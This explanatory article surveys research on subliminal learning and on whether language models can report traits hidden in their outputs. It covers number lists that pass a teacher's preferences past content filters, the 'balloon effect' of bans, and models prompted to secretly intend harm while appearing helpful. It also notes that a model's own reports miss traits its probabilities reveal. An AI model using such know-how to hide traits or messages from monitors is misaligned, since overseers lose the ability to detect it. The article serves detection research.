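# Can language models detect or report information they unintentionally encode in their own outputs?

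## What it means to encode information in an output and to report it

Large language models are neural networks that predict text, and chatbots and software agents write by making one such prediction after another. Their writing carries information that it never states. Word frequencies, punctuation and the choice of numbers can depend on which model wrote a passage, an instruction the reader never saw, or a preference the model acquired in training. Encoded information is anything about the writer or its instructions that someone can infer from a text's statistics, whether or not the text states it. A hidden trait is a preference or intention, from a prompt or from training, that shapes a model's outputs but is never mentioned in them.

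Whether a model can find and describe such information in its own writing is partly a scientific question about self-knowledge and partly a practical one. Developers use models to check the work of other models, sometimes copies of the same model, and the easiest way to investigate a suspicious output is to ask the model that wrote it.

### How a trace gets into a text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", their illustrative model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, a program picks one of these at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the context and runs the network again. If the pick was "all", the new probabilities put "the" at 0.77. The loop goes on until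 the model produces a marker that ends the response. (Strictly, models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

The chance that this model writes "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a text of any length is likewise the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it (*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, 2026). For a long text this product is tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

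Training, the system prompt and the sampling temperature can all change these probabilities. Training sets the network's weights, the fixed numbers it computes with. Training only on prediction, over a very large body of text, produces a base model. Further training on instructions and responses, on people's preferences between answers, and on problems with checkable solutions turns it into a post-trained model, which acts as an assistant. A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before the user's words without showing it to the user. It changes the context but not the weights. The sampling temperature adjusts the probabilities just before a token is picked. Values below 1 favour likely tokens, while values above 1 give unlikely ones a better chance.

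If any of these raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.46, the word will appear about two percentage points more often over thousands of continuations. Nobody has to intend this, and the word can be unrelated to the cause. Subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on outputs that never mention it, depends on the fact that unrelated words can be affected. But a program that always takes the most probable token will write the same text as before if the shift is too small to change which token comes first, so the text will contain no trace of the shift.

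Human writers leave traces of the same kind. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, asked whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve disputed essays in *The Federalist*, the newspaper series that argued for the United States Constitution. The two men's sentences were almost equally long, averaging 34.55 and 34.59 words, but Hamilton used the word "upon" about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. Mosteller and Wallace relied on filler words like this one and distrusted words like "war", whose rate depends more on the topic than on the author. They assigned all twelve essays to Madison. Topic can mislead in the same way with models, since a detector that seems to have found a hidden trait may only have found a difference in subject matter.

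### What a small bias is worth

"Upon" is an unusually strong signal. A weaker one shows why traces can be both real and invisible. Suppose that an ordinary writer of random digits uses each digit in 10% of places, while a biased writer uses the digit 8 in 12% of places and the other nine digits equally often. A reader who knows both habits wants to tell which writer produced a list.

Each 8 counts for the biased writer, by ln(0.12/0.10), or 0.182. Every other digit counts slightly against, by ln(0.88/0.90), or −0.022. The unit is the nat, a measure of evidence on the natural logarithmic scale. If the biased writer did produce the list, the average gain per digit is

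0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90) ≈ 0.0021 nats.

That is very little, but a thousand digits give about 2.1 nats. Since *e* to the power 2.1 is about 8, a reader who started at even odds ends at about 8 to 1.

The running total is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a text is under one hypothesis than under another, on a logarithmic scale. Researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well such a score separates two sources. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, 1.0 is perfect, and a value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. The figures for the two digit writers are as follows.

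| Length of list | Average evidence | Odds from an even start | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 digits (one line of ten three-digit numbers) | 0.06 nats | 1.07 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 digits | 2.1 nats | 8 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 digits | 10.5 nats | 37,000 to 1 | above 0.99 |

So a reader can identify the writer from a long list of numbers but not from one line. The result in the middle row is less certain than it may look, because about 15% of the biased writer's thousand-digit lists contain fewer than 110 eights and so point to the wrong writer. The evidence per digit also shrinks with the square of the bias. If a writer used 8 in 11% of places, each digit would provide only a quarter as much evidence, and the reader would need about four times as many digits.

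The reader in this example has a large advantage because they know what to look for. A thousand digits from the biased writer contain about 120 eights, but in a thousand digits from the ordinary writer, the most common digit, whichever it is, typically appears about 115 times. A reader with no hypothesis therefore has little reason to single out the eights.

Text from a language model obeys the same arithmetic, except that the probabilities change at every token. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, writes the score for a response *x* under two hypotheses A and B about the writer's hidden prompt as

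Λ(*x*) = log P(*x* | A) − log P(*x* | B),

and adds up the scores of many responses, as the digit reader adds up digits. A theorem of statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, guarantees that no other test separates A from B better at the same rate of false alarms. The guarantee holds only if the probabilities are those of the process that really produced the text. A different model's probabilities can still help, but they may miss some of the evidence.

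### Four questions about one trace

When a hidden instruction makes a model favour the digit 8, four questions are easily confused: whether the text contains this information, whether someone can read it from a model's probabilities or activations, whether it changes what the model does, and whether the model can state it.

A text encodes information about an instruction if the instruction changes how probable different texts are, whether or not any reader notices. Someone who has the generating model and knows the exact prompts can measure how much of this information is detectable, because no reader can do better than a test based on the log-likelihood ratio under the model's true probabilities.

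To detect a trait encoded in a text, a researcher can run the text through a model and add up the probabilities it assigns to the tokens under each hypothesis. The researcher can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the trait from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. Both are external measurements, and neither requires the model to write anything about the trait. If a measurement fails, the text may still encode the trait, since a better-matched model or a better probe might detect it.

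A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, because networks compute a great deal that has little effect on their output. To test whether the information has an effect, researchers steer the model by pushing its activations in the direction the probe identified, then check whether the output changes. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) uses steering to distinguish representations that have a causal role from those that can only be decoded. It also separates implicit recognition, which shows in a model's output probabilities, from explicit recognition, which the model reports in words. A model might therefore continue a list of digits differently because the list contains too many eights, but still answer "nothing unusual" when asked.

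A model reports encoded information by stating it in a self-report, which is what the model says in words about itself, its outputs or its internal states. One common test is the prompted classifier, a model that is shown a text and asked in words which source or trait produced it. Experimenters often score the classifier by its probabilities, which can be confused with those used in the log-likelihood ratio. Amram, for example, shows the model two candidate prompts and a response, and compares the probability of the answer "A" with that of the answer "B". These are probabilities of an answer about the text, while the log-likelihood ratio uses probabilities of the text itself, so the two measures may disagree.

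An answer to one of the four questions also doesn't settle the next. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gives an example from models that keep two kinds of memory, a store of earlier tokens and a running summary of them. The experimenters tell the model to answer only in French and then leave it only the store of tokens. The model can still state the instruction, but it doesn't follow it. It names French when asked which language it should use, yet replies in English when greeted in English. A model can also state a trait that its text does not contain. If a model is told that it loves owls and is then asked for two plus two, it will write "4", just as it would have if it hadn't been told. If it then reports a love of owls, the report is correct, but it cannot have come from the "4".

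### The same conversation and a fresh copy

The owl case works because the instruction is still in the model's context. Any experiment on self-report needs to specify what the context contains when the model is questioned.

Within a single conversation, the context usually still includes the system prompt, so the model may be able to answer by looking up the instruction. It also has stored activations. At each attention layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes the store of these, the KV cache, as data that the model keeps from the context, separate from its weights. The entries do not change when later tokens arrive, a property that *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states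 formally. Whatever the network computed while it wrote the first 8, with the instruction in its context, is therefore still available a thousand digits later.

A fresh copy has the same weights and sees only the text. It computes new activations for the digits without the instruction, and these will generally differ from the old ones even though the digits are identical. In *MEMENTO* (2026), models write summaries of their own reasoning and continue from those. One experiment isolates the difference in activations by keeping the words of a summary fixed and comparing the activations the model stored while the original reasoning was visible with those recomputed from the shorter text.

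A correct answer from a fresh copy of the model is thus evidence that the text carries the information and that the model can put it into words. In the same conversation, the model may answer correctly just by reading the prompt. A wrong answer there is stronger evidence that the model can't report the information than a wrong answer from a fresh copy, because the model had more information to use.

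Two complications blur the line. First, a trait can come from a prompt or from training. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a prompt changes only the context and the activations, and whatever the model learned from it is lost when the conversation ends. A trait that training put into the weights is present in every copy, so a fresh copy of a specially trained model has the trait even if it has never seen the text. Second, a model may not have taken part in the conversation it is continuing. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that anyone can give one model the conversation history of another, and the recipient can carry on as if it had been there from the start. A prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it, does this on a small scale. Self-recognition, the ability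 to tell text one wrote from text written by someone else, is therefore separate from the ability to decode a trait, and a model could recognise a list of digits as its own without knowing that it favours 8.

### Codes, traces and introspection

The excess of eights might also be a message. Two parties could agree beforehand that 12% eights means "yes" and 10% means "no", and the list would then look exactly like the biased writer's list. A deliberate code differs from an unintended trace in its history, because a code follows a rule, fixed in advance, for turning a chosen message into text and back. Steganography is hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary. Encoded reasoning is reasoning written in a form that people cannot read, without any attempt to make it look ordinary. A writer who follows a rule might be able to state it, but an unintended trace has no rule behind it for the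 writer to remember, so success at reporting one is little evidence of success at reporting the other.

Some experiments fall between the two. Amram tells a model to imbue its answers with its love of an animal, then asks it for only sequences of numbers. Amram is asking the model to let that love influence the text, but without giving it a code for doing so.

Correct self-reports can come about in different ways. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and holds up the thermometer when the person wakes. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else in the room. By contrast, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example of hunger, which you can recognize without watching yourself, while other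 people have to rely on your face, your words or a measurement.

Introspection, in the sense that matters for self-monitoring, resembles the hunger case. It is a self-report caused by the internal state it describes, not inferred from visible text, though researchers dispute the formal criteria. Privileged access would make introspection worth having. A model has such access when it can use information about itself that an outside reader of the same text cannot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the proposal that models have this advantage under suitable questioning.

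If a model counts 120 eights in its own list and reports that it likes the digit, it has used only evidence available to any reader. The report may be true and useful to an overseer, but the overseer could have counted the eights too. To show introspection, an experimenter needs a case where the model can't infer the answer from the text. One way is concept injection, in which the experimenter adds the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model and asks about it before the model has written anything that could reveal the answer.

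## How a hidden preference gets into unrelated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave the first report of subliminal learning. A model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. Later studies have learned a good deal about how the preference gets into the numbers, but they disagree about how much of the trace it leaves there is related to owls.

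### The owl experiment

Researchers repeating the experiment use a system prompt to tell an assistant model, the teacher, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time, and to ask it to imbue its answers with that love (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*). They then ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) includes an answer from an owl teacher built on Gemma, a family of small models from Google. Given the numbers 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483 and asked for up to ten more, the teacher wrote the same five numbers twice, in two different orders.

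Next the experimenters filter the answers. Hadley and Gultepe kept only lists of whole numbers below 1,000 with a consistent separator, so no word about owls could get through. The student starts as a copy of the model without the owl prompt, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's lists more probable. Finally the experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal in fifty wordings. They also train a control student on lists from a model that had no owl prompt, since training on numbers might by itself change a model's favourite animal.

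*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, students of the owl teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes a more worrying version, in which the teachers gave answers that seemed malicious. Students trained on these teachers' number lists also gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The effect appeared only when teacher and student were very similar networks, such as two versions of one base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which tries to use a teacher's data to describe its trait in words, says only that the effect is most consistent in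 that case.

According to Scientific American, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait. That reply concerns the model's answers, but the probabilities a model assigns to the text can reveal more.

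The effect replicates unevenly across models and traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested three models whose weights anyone can download. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, while the student of a teacher that preferred Trump named him in about 78%. But when the teacher preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student named that animal less often than the control student did. Another of the models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

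### A signal too weak to see in one list

Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier to separate the lists of a panda-loving teacher from those of the control. It reached an AUC of 0.53. Both sets of lists had the same odd peaks, mostly at numbers with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678, and no particular number distinguished one set from the other.

An AUC of 0.53 is close to guessing, but it applies to single lists. If it reflects a real difference and the lists are independent, the evidence accumulates across lists, as it did for the biased digits. Judging a hundred lists from one source together would then give an AUC of about 0.77, and a thousand would give about 0.99. The student trained on ten thousand lists. If the true value is 0.50, the student must have picked up patterns that this classifier cannot represent.

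*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests two explanations for why the student needs so many lists. A small set of lists might not contain enough information about the trait, or it might contain enough but bury it in noise. The teacher was given its trait through a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations at every token. The student had to learn a vector of its own, so the match between the two could be measured directly. Some students saw only the tokens the teacher had written, while others saw the teacher's full probabilities for the next token at each position. Students given the full probabilities matched the teacher's vector almost perfectly after a few hundred lists, while those given only the written tokens fell well short even after tens of thousands.

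So noise is the main obstacle, at least in this setting. The full probabilities show at once that 8 has a 12% chance, whereas a list shows only which digits happened to come up. Chen and colleagues approximate the push that training gives the student's vector Δ_S towards the teacher's vector Δ_T as

F(Δ_T − Δ_S) − ξ,

where ξ is the sampling error and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction in activation space affects the numbers. Along a direction of strength λ, and with a learning rate η, *k* steps of training recover the fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)^*k* of the teacher's vector. Directions that barely affect the numbers therefore need very many steps, and the same steps magnify the error. If training runs to the end, the error left in such a direction has a typical size of 1/√(λN), where N is the number of tokens. Fresh lists increase N. More passes over the same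 lists do not, which is why repetition is a poor substitute for new data.

### How the preference reaches the numbers

The teachers' lists differ at only a few tokens, which Simon Schrodi and colleagues located in 2025 and called divergence tokens (the idea is summarised in *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026). At most positions the text so far leaves little choice, so an owl teacher and a cat teacher would write the same token. At some positions several tokens are about equally plausible, and the system prompt can change which one the teacher writes.

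In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how much such positions matter, using one teacher that loved ravens and another that loved snails. Students trained on only the 12% of tokens where the two teachers' probabilities diverged ended up 1.17 times as far apart in their preferences as students trained on all the tokens. Students trained without those tokens ended up only 0.14 times as far apart.

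Divergence tokens show where the trait is encoded, but not why a preference for cats would affect the choice between two numbers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that a system prompt acts much like a steering vector. They computed a vector as the average difference between the model's activations under a trait prompt and under a neutral one. When they subtracted this vector from the teacher's activations but kept the trait prompt, the teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the trait. Adding the vector without the prompt was enough to make the numbers transmit the trait again. Training also shifted the student's activations in a direction closely aligned with this vector, and undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the trait from the student's answers.

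On this account, a vector for "cat" makes the model more inclined to mention cats and also disturbs unrelated tokens in ways specific to that model. The filter removes the mentions but leaves the disturbances. A student with the same weights can imitate the disturbances by learning the vector, which also makes it more inclined to mention cats. A different model has different disturbances, so it has nothing to learn from these. The account also predicts some failures of transfer. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change Qwen's stated favourite animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

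Hadley and Gultepe's results fit this account less well. Their students of steered teachers copied the teacher's vector, but their students of prompted teachers did not, even though they had clearly acquired the preference. A vector trained directly on a prompted teacher's lists did not pass on the trait, and Morgulis and Hewitt found the same in preliminary experiments. Part of the conflict may come from how the vectors were derived. Blank and colleagues used the trait prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests such as "Tell me about cats". But that difference cannot explain why the vector trained directly on the lists failed. Blank and colleagues do not claim that steering vectors account for the whole effect.

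The disturbances may be meaningful or accidental. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or its weights might link cats to certain numbers by accident. Hadley and Gultepe reasoned that random noise in the weights would weaken a meaningful link and add to accidental ones. They made a noisy copy of each model and used it as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, Meta's open-weight model. This shows that accidental structure can carry a trait, but not that it does so in an ordinary model. Hadley and Gultepe tried only one kind of noise and say that it may not be the driving factor.

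Some of the trace is meaningful. Kim and Choi compared teachers with preferences for 28 animals and found that those preferring large, fast animals tended to write larger numbers. The lion teacher wrote 6.6 percentage points more numbers of 700 and above than a neutral teacher, while the mouse teacher wrote slightly fewer. Across the animals, this tendency had a correlation of 0.50 with the logarithm of body weight. But students don't seem to acquire the preference through this pattern. When Kim and Choi resampled the raven and snail teachers' answers so that both had the same average first digit, the students' preferences differed as much as before. A person who noticed the lion teacher's large numbers would therefore have found a real sign of its preference without finding the part of the signal that trains the student.

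### The balloon effect

A developer who wants to clean such data might ban the tokens that reveal a trait. Kim and Choi tested this approach with two small models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B), 16 traits (eight rare animals and eight emotions) and six formats without words: three-digit numbers, punctuation, mathematical operators, hexadecimal codes, DNA-like strings and one-line computer code. They call each of the 192 combinations a cell.

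In each cell, the researchers compared a trait teacher with a neutral one and looked for a character that the trait teacher used more often at a particular position. They counted the excess only if it passed a noise threshold and appeared again in the second half of the data. Each half had 12,288 answers per teacher. They then banned that character at that position, generated new answers and looked again. For example, a slug-loving teacher wrote 8 as the second digit slightly more often than the neutral teacher. When they banned that, it wrote too many 3s in third place, and when they banned those, it wrote too many 8s there. After they banned those 8s, no further excess passed the threshold.

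A new excess appeared after a ban in 102 of the 192 cells, and in none of 24 runs that compared neutral prompts with each other. Kim and Choi compare this to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. Part of the effect occurs because banning a character redistributes its probability among the remaining characters. This redistribution explained 56% of the size of the channels that opened only after bans on numbers, but only 12–13% on DNA-like strings and hexadecimal codes.

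The new excesses were also still specific to the trait. Kim and Choi imposed each of six bans on all eight of Qwen's rare-animal teachers. In 45 of the 48 cases, a teacher's pattern in one half of the data was closer to its own pattern in the other half than to any other teacher's, compared with 6 expected by chance. The model's trait-specific activations also kept almost the same direction throughout the bans.

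In a harsher test, the experimenters banned every symbol the format needs, such as all digits in a list of numbers. The snail teacher then wrote "Snail" repeatedly. When they banned the name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote "snill", "snoo" and "snip". The excess almost never moved to words of related meaning. Nobody would use such a ban in practice, since it makes the task impossible, but it shows how close the teacher is to writing the trait's name when it writes numbers.

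The results above all concern teachers that got their trait from a system prompt. Kim and Choi also trained teachers to name a favourite animal or emotion, and those teachers behaved quite differently.

| | Prompted teachers | Fine-tuned teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with an over-represented character before any ban | 131 of 192 | 0 of 144 |
| Cells with a new one after a ban | 102 of 192 | none, as there was nothing to ban |
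| Cells where the trait's name appears once all the format's symbols are banned | 104 of 192 | 136 of 192 |

The fine-tuned teachers had learned something narrower than a preference. Training had raised the probability of the first fragment of the animal's name, such as "ch" for "chub", almost everywhere, even in the middle of a number list. When the experimenters banned that fragment, no measurable trace remained. A prompted teacher instead represents the animal as a concept with a size, a speed and a name, each of which can affect the output. This difference may not hold for every kind of fine-tuning, because Kim and Choi used one short recipe of 75 training steps. A fine-tuned teacher's lists may still carry a trait when the table shows a zero, since Blank and colleagues note that fine-tuned teachers in the original study also passed on their preferences.

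Bans partly protect students. A ban on four character positions left 64% of the difference between raven and snail students. A ban on fourteen left 26%, even though the two teachers' character frequencies still differed by 81% of the original amount, so the visible difference does not reliably predict what a student will learn. Kim and Choi achieved a 46% reduction without any ban by intervening inside the teacher. They found sixteen attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that relay the trait, and replaced their output with the neutral teacher's while the trait teacher wrote its numbers. Doing the same with twenty random heads made no detectable difference. They tested this on one pair of animals in one model.

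### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Hidden preferences can pass through ordinary prose as well as number lists, even when the prose is checked for content. Gisler and colleagues asked a teacher to paraphrase a thousand sentences unrelated to animals. They kept only paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and removed any that contained words connected with the teacher's favorite animal. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher then chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls.

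In a second experiment, a teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased insults about them, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." Its students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant increase, so exposure to text about dolphins does not explain the effect. A second model rechecked the paraphrases that had passed the filter and rejected only about 1–2% of them, though no human raters judged them. Small shifts of meaning may have slipped through, but to explain the result they would have to outweigh the hostility to dolphins throughout the dataset.

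### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these students did not have all their weights retrained. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions the correction can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer rises with rank and then falls. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found no effect under full fine-tuning. Taken alone, these results would suggest that subliminal learning is specific to LoRA.

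According to a reply in July 2026, such comparisons had used a single learning rate for every rank. With a learning rate suited to each rank and enough data, the trait appeared at every rank and under full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning needed far more than the usual 10,000 lists, and came close to LoRA only as the number approached a million. Morgulis and Hewitt, who cite the reply, obtained transfer under full fine-tuning from 10,000 lists by using steered teachers, whose signal is stronger.

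Whether an experiment detects the effect also depends on how it is measured. Kim and Choi trained all the weights of their students on only 3,072 answers and detected a difference between raven and snail students. They measured the probabilities of the two names, and the difference was at most about 0.04 on the natural logarithmic scale, which changes the odds by about 4%. Only counting favourite animals in the students' answers would almost certainly have missed it. The claim that the effect needs LoRA therefore no longer holds, although LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce with little data.

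Nief and colleagues also found that, regardless of rank, their students showed the trait mainly when the test used the same system prompt as training. A student trained on a wolf teacher's lists under Qwen's default prompt answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time under that prompt and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt produced most of the effect. A tester who uses a different prompt could easily conclude that the student has no hidden preference.

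### What the student acquires

Saying that a student model "comes to love owls" is often inaccurate, because the student may pick up mostly the topic of its teacher's preference and not the attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-haters in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Attitude did matter for the colour crimson. Students of the teacher that loved it named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, but students of the teacher that hated it did so in only 3%. Kim and Choi's measurements suggest that attitude often gets lost because prompting a model to love, hate or merely think about a thing changes its activations in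 similar ways.

Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students can develop preferences for traits similar, but not identical, to the teacher's. Nief and colleagues' students of a wolf-preferring teacher, for example, often named the wolverine. Skills can also pass from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that was trained to count letters in lists of words and then answered unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

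These cases complicate any test of whether a model can report what its text encodes. A model might read the cat-hater's numbers correctly and still answer that their writer loves cats. An experimenter would have to decide whether to count that answer as a success.

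## Asking a model about hidden traits compared with reading its probabilities

Cloud said that, when asked, a model does no better than chance at matching its own numbers to a trait. In October 2026 Amram asked models which of two hidden prompts had produced a text, and also measured how probable the text was under each prompt. For several traits, the probabilities reliably identified the prompt, while the model that had written the text answered little better than chance. For others, the two methods did about equally well, and in one case the model's answers were almost always wrong.

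### How the test works

The writers in Amram's experiments are copies of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a small post-trained model. Some have the familiar system prompt about loving an animal, either owls or eagles, or a matching one about trains. Others have a prompt that says they secretly want to harm the user, or to become the user's closest friend, but that the situation offers no opportunity and they should act helpful, harmless and honest. One has no added prompt. Each writer produces 1,000 short lists of numbers and answers 300 everyday moral dilemmas four times each, in two or three sentences. In one dilemma, a cashier has handed over $20 too much in change.

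Amram then filters the written answers in three steps. The first filter removes answers that mention animals, nature or trains, including 48% of the owl writer's answers. The second removes answers containing words such as "harm" and "secret". In the third, another copy of Olmo removes answers it judges harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's reply. Even before filtering, the secretly harmful writer's answers showed little sign of its trait. When Amram gave it easy chances to do harm, a judge rated 5.8% of its answers harmful, the same rate as for the writer with no prompt.

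To decode what remains, Amram uses a method called persona-header likelihood evaluation (PHLE). It needs the base model, which is Olmo before its training as an assistant, and a header for each hypothesis. A header is a short piece of plain text that introduces a series of dialogues between people and an AI assistant and then describes the assistant. For the owl hypothesis the description begins "The assistant loves owls". After it come the user's question *q* and the writer's response *x*. The base model writes nothing. A program runs it over the text and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, then does the same with the rival header. The score is the difference:

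Λ_AB(*x*) = log P(*x* | h_A(*q*)) − log P(*x* | h_B(*q*)),

where h_A(*q*) is the header for hypothesis A followed by the question. Amram then adds up the scores of up to thirty responses, each to a different question.

The method uses no training or labelled examples. Amram chose a base model to test the Persona Selection Model, a hypothesis from Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic that post-training selects a character the base model has already learned to imitate. If so, a base model that has just processed a description of an owl-loving assistant should assign higher probabilities to what such an assistant writes, including numbers.

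Amram compares PHLE with a ceiling and a baseline. The ceiling is the same score computed with the generating model's own probabilities under the real system prompts. These are the probabilities that really produced the text, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test can beat it. (The filtering makes the ceiling slightly inexact, since the probabilities take no account of it.)

The baseline is a prompted classifier, either Olmo Instruct or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which must choose between the two real system prompts by replying A or B. Amram averages the difference between the two letters' log-probabilities over both orders of the prompts, so that any general bias toward the letter A cancels out. He then adds up the scores as before.

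By Bayes' rule, the classifier and the ceiling aim at the same quantity. If a model's answers agreed with its own probabilities, and it started from even odds, then

log P("A") − log P("B") = Λ_AB(*x*).

If a model distinguishes two writers well by the probabilities it assigns to their text but badly when asked about them directly, its probabilities contain information that its answers don't express. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) had already used this kind of difference for ordinary classification tasks. It scored how probable a text was given each label, whereas the usual method scores how probable each label is given the text. Scoring the text worked significantly better when the model had only a few examples to learn from. This method forces the model to account for every word of the text, while a model that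 predicts the label directly can ignore most of them.

### Results with thirty answers

The table gives AUCs from Amram's main experiments. "Ceiling" means the generating model's probabilities under the real prompts, and "asked" means the prompted classifier.

| Writers compared | Ceiling, 1 answer | PHLE, 1 answer | PHLE, 30 answers | Olmo asked, 30 answers | GPT-4.1 asked, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
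| Owl and train, numbers | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Owl and eagle, numbers | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Owl and no prompt, numbers | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Owl and train, text | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Owl and eagle, text | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Owl and no prompt, text | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 0.5 |
| Secret harm and no prompt, text | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
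| Secret harm and secret friend, text | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.64 or less | 0.64 |

The gap is widest for the secret intentions. In one dilemma, a member of a group assignment did very little work. The secretly harmful writer advises speaking to them privately and finding a fair solution together, while the secretly friendly writer advises raising the matter politely with the team. The first answer scores +0.7 nats towards secret harm and the second −1.4. Amram read many such pairs and found it very hard to see any secret intention in them.

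The comparison of secret harm with no prompt also allows the cleanest test of asking a model against reading its probabilities, because the same Olmo model can do both. Using the two real prompts, its probabilities separate the writers with an AUC of 0.97 from one answer and 1.00 from ten. When the model is shown the same two prompts and asked which one produced an answer, its AUC is 0.36 after thirty answers.

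The judge that removed suspicious answers was also a copy of Olmo, so it may have put the asked model at a disadvantage by removing answers that Olmo would have classified correctly. The effect is probably small, because the judge and the filter for "harm" and similar words together removed 12% of the secretly harmful writer's remaining answers and 13% of those from the writer with no prompt.

The gap is smaller or absent in other comparisons. On owl and eagle numbers, both classifiers come close to PHLE, whose uncertainty there is 0.05. An earlier version of the study used this comparison as its main example, but Amram replaced it after correcting the classifiers to score both answer orders. A model can thus seem unable to report a trait because of how the experimenter asked the question. Olmo's answers were perfect when the comparison was between owl text and text written with no prompt.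 Even after filtering, the owl text had obvious peculiarities. 56% of the owl writer's answers used "I", compared with 4% of the ordinary ones, and "love" was also more common. GPT-4.1 scored at chance on the same answers, perhaps because it did not associate these habits with owls.

### How weak evidence adds up

PHLE's AUC of 0.62 for a single list of numbers is not much better than guessing, yet it rises to 0.96 for thirty lists. Simple arithmetic accounts for the whole increase. If the scores of the two writers follow bell curves, the AUC determines how far apart the curves are. The distance in standard deviations is √2 times the z-score of the AUC, according to *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020). The z-score of 0.62 is about 0.305, the point on a standard bell curve that has 62% of the area below it. For one list, then,

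d₁ = √2 × 0.305 ≈ 0.43.

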